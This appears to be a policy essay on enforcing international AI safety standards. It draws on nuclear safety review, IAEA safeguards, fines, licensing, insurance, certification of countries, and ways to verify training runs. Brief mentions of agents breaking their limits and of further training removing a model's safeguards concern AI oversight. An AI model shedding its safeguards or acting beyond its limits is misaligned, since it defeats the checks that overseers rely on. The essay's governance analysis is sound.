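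### Nuclear safety relies on embarrassment

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, each member writes a report every three years on the safety of its civilian nuclear power plants. Other members read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. Poor answers may embarrass a government, but the convention has no sanctions, such as fines or reactor shutdowns.

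This peer review lets engineers compare problems without lawyers in the room, and it made the treaty easy to join. But the review depends on what governments choose to report. Japan was a member from the start, and years of reviews had not corrected the poor tsunami protection and weak regulator that contributed to the Fukushima disaster in March 2011.

In 2013, Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen the treaty. It would have required countries to design and build new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Countries would also have had to apply these goals to existing plants when deciding on improvements, which could mean very expensive work on old reactors. Opponents, including the United States, argued that ratification would take years and would leave members under different rules in the meantime.

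Members met in February 2015 and couldn't agree on the amendment. Instead, they unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has much the same goals but isn't legally binding. For existing plants, it calls for "reasonably practicable" improvements. Members agreed to cover the declaration in their reports, so reviewers could now ask about it.

The EU had already put similar goals into a binding directive in July 2014. Countries negotiating AI standards could do the same, with a smaller group adopting a strict rule while the full membership debates a weaker one. But a group without the United States or China would leave out most frontier developers.

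### Safeguards can end at the Security Council

Nuclear safeguards are much stricter because their purpose is to catch governments that may be cheating. A case moves through four stages:

1. A country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA.
2. Inspectors count the material, check seals and cameras, and take samples.
3. If something doesn't add up, they report it to the IAEA's Director General, who takes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 countries.
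4. The Board can demand a remedy. If it finds that the country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December. North Korea is a less encouraging case. The Board referred it to the Council too, but the country announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

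Both models could be useful for AI. A developer with sloppy tests is like the operator of an unsafe reactor, and may improve if other experts criticize its work. A government that hides a forbidden training run is like one that diverts uranium, and other experts won't find the run just by asking questions. But the safeguards route would fail against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, because each can veto a Security Council resolution.

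### The levers over AI developers

National governments hold most of the available levers.

| Lever | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Regulators and courts | Often too small, or too unlikely |
| Licences | The government where the developer works | Needs a regulator with the power to refuse |
| Auditors | Whoever appoints them | The company usually pays, and auditors can only report |
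| Market access | Any country with many customers | The developer's government may retaliate |
| Chips and cloud computing | The few countries that control the supply | Smuggling, and rivals making their own |
| Public procurement | Governments as customers | Little effect on a company that doesn't want the contract |
| Insurance | Insurers, if the law requires cover | Nobody has good data for pricing rare disasters |

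The largest fines are in the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines cover intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, including failure to report a serious incident, and refusals to give the Commission information or access to the model. National authorities can fine companies up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for using AI in ways the Act prohibits.

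California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum per violation.

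Auditors, including those that six companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord, need a regulator that can act on their findings. Many public testers need one too. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied have the power to act on what they find. Outside the EU, none of those jurisdictions legally requires a model's developer to evaluate it.

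Requiring a licence would be stronger than imposing a fine, because a company can treat a fine as a business cost but can't legally operate without a licence. Licensing could be abused, as could an order to stop training, so it would need published criteria and a quick appeal process.

Insurance is attractive because the insurer has its own money at stake. If the law required $1 billion of cover before a developer could run high-risk tests, insurers would want to inspect the developer's containment measures before selling it. But they may refuse to sell it at all. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies.

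### When reporting pays

Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody outside the company knows about, and reporting it would cost $50 million in lost customers and lawsuits. If the developer said nothing, there would be a 20% chance of someone finding out, and it would then lose the same $50 million and pay a $1 million fine.

Expected cost of hiding the incident = 20% × ($50 million + $1 million) = $10.2 million

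Hiding is therefore almost $40 million cheaper than reporting. The fine contributes just $200,000 to the calculation, so doubling it would change almost nothing.

| Chance of discovery | Fine | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 million | $50 million | $10.2 million | Hide |
| 20% | $250 million | $50 million | $60 million | Report |
| 50% | $1 million | $50 million | $25.5 million | Hide |
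| 50% | $60 million | $50 million | $55 million | Report |
| 50% | $1 million | $20 million | $25.5 million | Report |

With a 20% chance of discovery, the fine has to exceed $200 million for reporting to cost a developer less than not reporting. The EU could impose a fine that large on a developer with a turnover above about $6.7 billion, but California couldn't for a single violation. If the fine stayed at $1 million, the chance of discovery would have to rise above 98%.

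The last row is the most promising for a government that can't pass large fines. It combines better detection with a lower cost of reporting. A safe harbour might lower that cost, as might a rule that makes every developer report, so that the honest one doesn't stand out. A developer is then better off reporting than staying silent, even with a fine as small as California's.

A daily fine would also discourage late reports. At $1 million a day, OpenAI would have owed $29 million for its 29-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach, if Australian law had required a report on the first day.

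Real companies don't behave exactly like this. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents that might otherwise never have come out, without the threat of a large fine. Engineers have consciences, and executives may fear a cover-up more than the original incident. But those disclosures don't show how many incidents companies kept secret, and a standard has to work on the least scrupulous developer too.

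### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to give an AI standard the kind of force that aviation's market bans have. Their plan has four parts:

1. Countries set up an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. The organisation certifies a country if its laws and regulators meet those standards. It doesn't certify individual companies or models.
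3. Certified countries ban imports of goods from uncertified ones if AI contributed to any stage of their production.
4. They may also stop selling uncertified countries the inputs for AI, such as specialised chips. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification.

If Norway lost its certificate, for example, its companies could no longer sell AI services, or products made with them, to certified countries, so they would have a strong reason to press their government for better rules. Each government would police its own developers and the organisation would only judge how well each government did this, so foreign inspectors wouldn't need to enter private laboratories.

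The import ban is the weakest part. AI will soon contribute to almost everything a modern economy makes, and a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. A ban that broad would also invite disputes under world trade law. A narrower version could cover only AI services, models and chips, which are easier to identify.

Later arguments about AI regulation also bear on the plan, although most were not direct replies to it. Christoph, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, thinks market access gives less power over AI than it did over data protection, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and add paperwork for strict countries. Iradukunda disagrees, because the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and building a separate model for each market would cost too much. Iradukunda's point is stronger for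 frontier models, and a rule on containment during training can't vary by customer anyway.

The most serious objection comes from Leicht, who believes that no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. A certificate is valuable only if the certified countries include the markets and chip suppliers that others need, so the plan would be difficult to carry out without the United States.

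Poorer countries might object that a club of rich ones was keeping the technology for itself. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues point out the same criticism of the nuclear regime. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal would, like the Trager plan, restrict supplies to countries that stay out, but it tries to address this objection by also promising to share the benefits of AI with countries that join.

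### What outsiders can check

An outsider can learn a surprising amount about where frontier training could take place, and very little about what happens there.

| Source | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres, their cooling and their power lines | What the computers are doing |
| Chip sales and customs records | Roughly how many chips a company or country has | Smuggled chips, and who is renting the rest |
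| Electricity use | Whether a site is running at full power | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented many chips, and for how long | Work on a developer's own machines |
| Staff reports | Hidden incidents, skipped tests, false statements | Anything staff don't see or are too afraid to report |

A low limit on training is much harder to verify than a high one, because smaller runs need fewer chips and less power. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, the 29,000 chips in the earlier example of a 9 × 10^25 run use about 44 megawatts, as much as some 35,000 American homes. Power use on that scale is hard to hide from a satellite or a power company. A run of 10^24 operations over the same 90 days needs only about 320 chips and half a megawatt, and would fit in an ordinary office building.

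Cloud companies could help check compliance and enforce the standard. Ansari discusses proposals for them to verify their customers' identities, keep records and cut off those who break the rules. Ansari also rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control a model in use, and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model itself.

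Satellite images can't show whether a developer ran its safety tests honestly, whether an agent broke its limits or whether someone copied a model's weights. To find out, inspectors need access to the developer or information from its staff. California's law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. These channels cost little to run and may reveal problems that inspectors would miss, but they are much less likely to work in a country that jails people for talking to foreigners.

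Random checks of logs would also help. If inspectors examined one in ten test runs, an incident that appeared in a single run would have a 10% chance of being in their sample. If it appeared in 20 runs, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be 88%. Inspectors would still have to recognise the incident, and the logs would have to be complete.

### The two leading powers

The methods that worked on Kyrgyzstan won't work on the United States or China, for which Russia is a better comparison. ICAO issued a significant safety concern about Russia in 2022 (Aviation Week, *ICAO Places Red Flag On Russia’s Ability To Oversee Commercial Fleet*), and the FAA downgraded Russia's air safety rating (AVweb, *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating*). But Western governments had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines after the invasion of Ukraine, so the downgrade added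 little to the restrictions they faced.

Restricting chip sales has the same problem. The United States already restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, so it can't threaten to start if China breaks a safety standard. It could offer to relax these restrictions in return for compliance, but Amodei and others want to keep them.

Mutual trust won't solve this soon either. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes Trump's warnings that regulation would help China and Chinese accusations that America wants an AI monopoly. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the two leaders could make room for cooperation just by acknowledging that both countries face the risks.

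The remaining option is reciprocity, in which each side complies for as long as it can see the other doing so. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. Each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check what left it. The treaty ended in 2019 as such deals often do, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

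Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips going in and out, but someone could still send a model out over the network. Inspectors would need a trustworthy record of what the chips had been used for, and nobody has yet built one that both governments would accept. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers felt vulnerable and saw a shared interest in restraint. If the same is true of AI, better inspection technology won't be enough.

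Hatz also describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to deter a rush for superintelligence with the threat of sabotage. Each rival would know that the other could disable its AI projects. This needs no treaty, but each side must judge correctly what the other is building, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war.

### Military projects, downloadable models and states that stay out

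Trager and colleagues limit their plan to civilian AI, which makes it easier for governments to sign but also to evade. A military data centre looks like any other from above, so a government could move a forbidden training run to a military site and claim it was defence work. Governments could partly address this by declaring how many advanced chips their armed forces hold, without opening their facilities to inspectors. Other countries could then compare the total with known sales. A large gap would be suspicious, although smuggling or bad records might also explain it.

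Downloadable models are harder to regulate because nobody can recall them, so enforcement has to happen before release. Ansari notes that further training can also remove a model's internal safeguards. Controls outside the model can survive such training. Cloud companies could refuse to run a version that had failed its tests, and download sites could remove it, which would at least make large-scale use harder. These controls would not stop someone from running it on their own machine. The standard should therefore be strictest just before a developer releases the weights.

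Countries may stay out of an agreement so they can use lax rules to attract developers. AI developers could register in a lenient country just as easily as the airlines that held Kyrgyz certificates but had their offices elsewhere. Regulators can respond by looking at where a developer's staff, computers and customers are. A port can inspect and detain a dangerous foreign ship, whatever flag it flies, and a country can likewise bar a model from its market if the developer won't show its test results.

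Other countries will stay out because they can't afford the evaluators and investigators that membership requires. Punishing them would achieve little. The FAA set a better precedent with Mexico when it restricted the country's airlines and sent people to help fix the problem at the same time.
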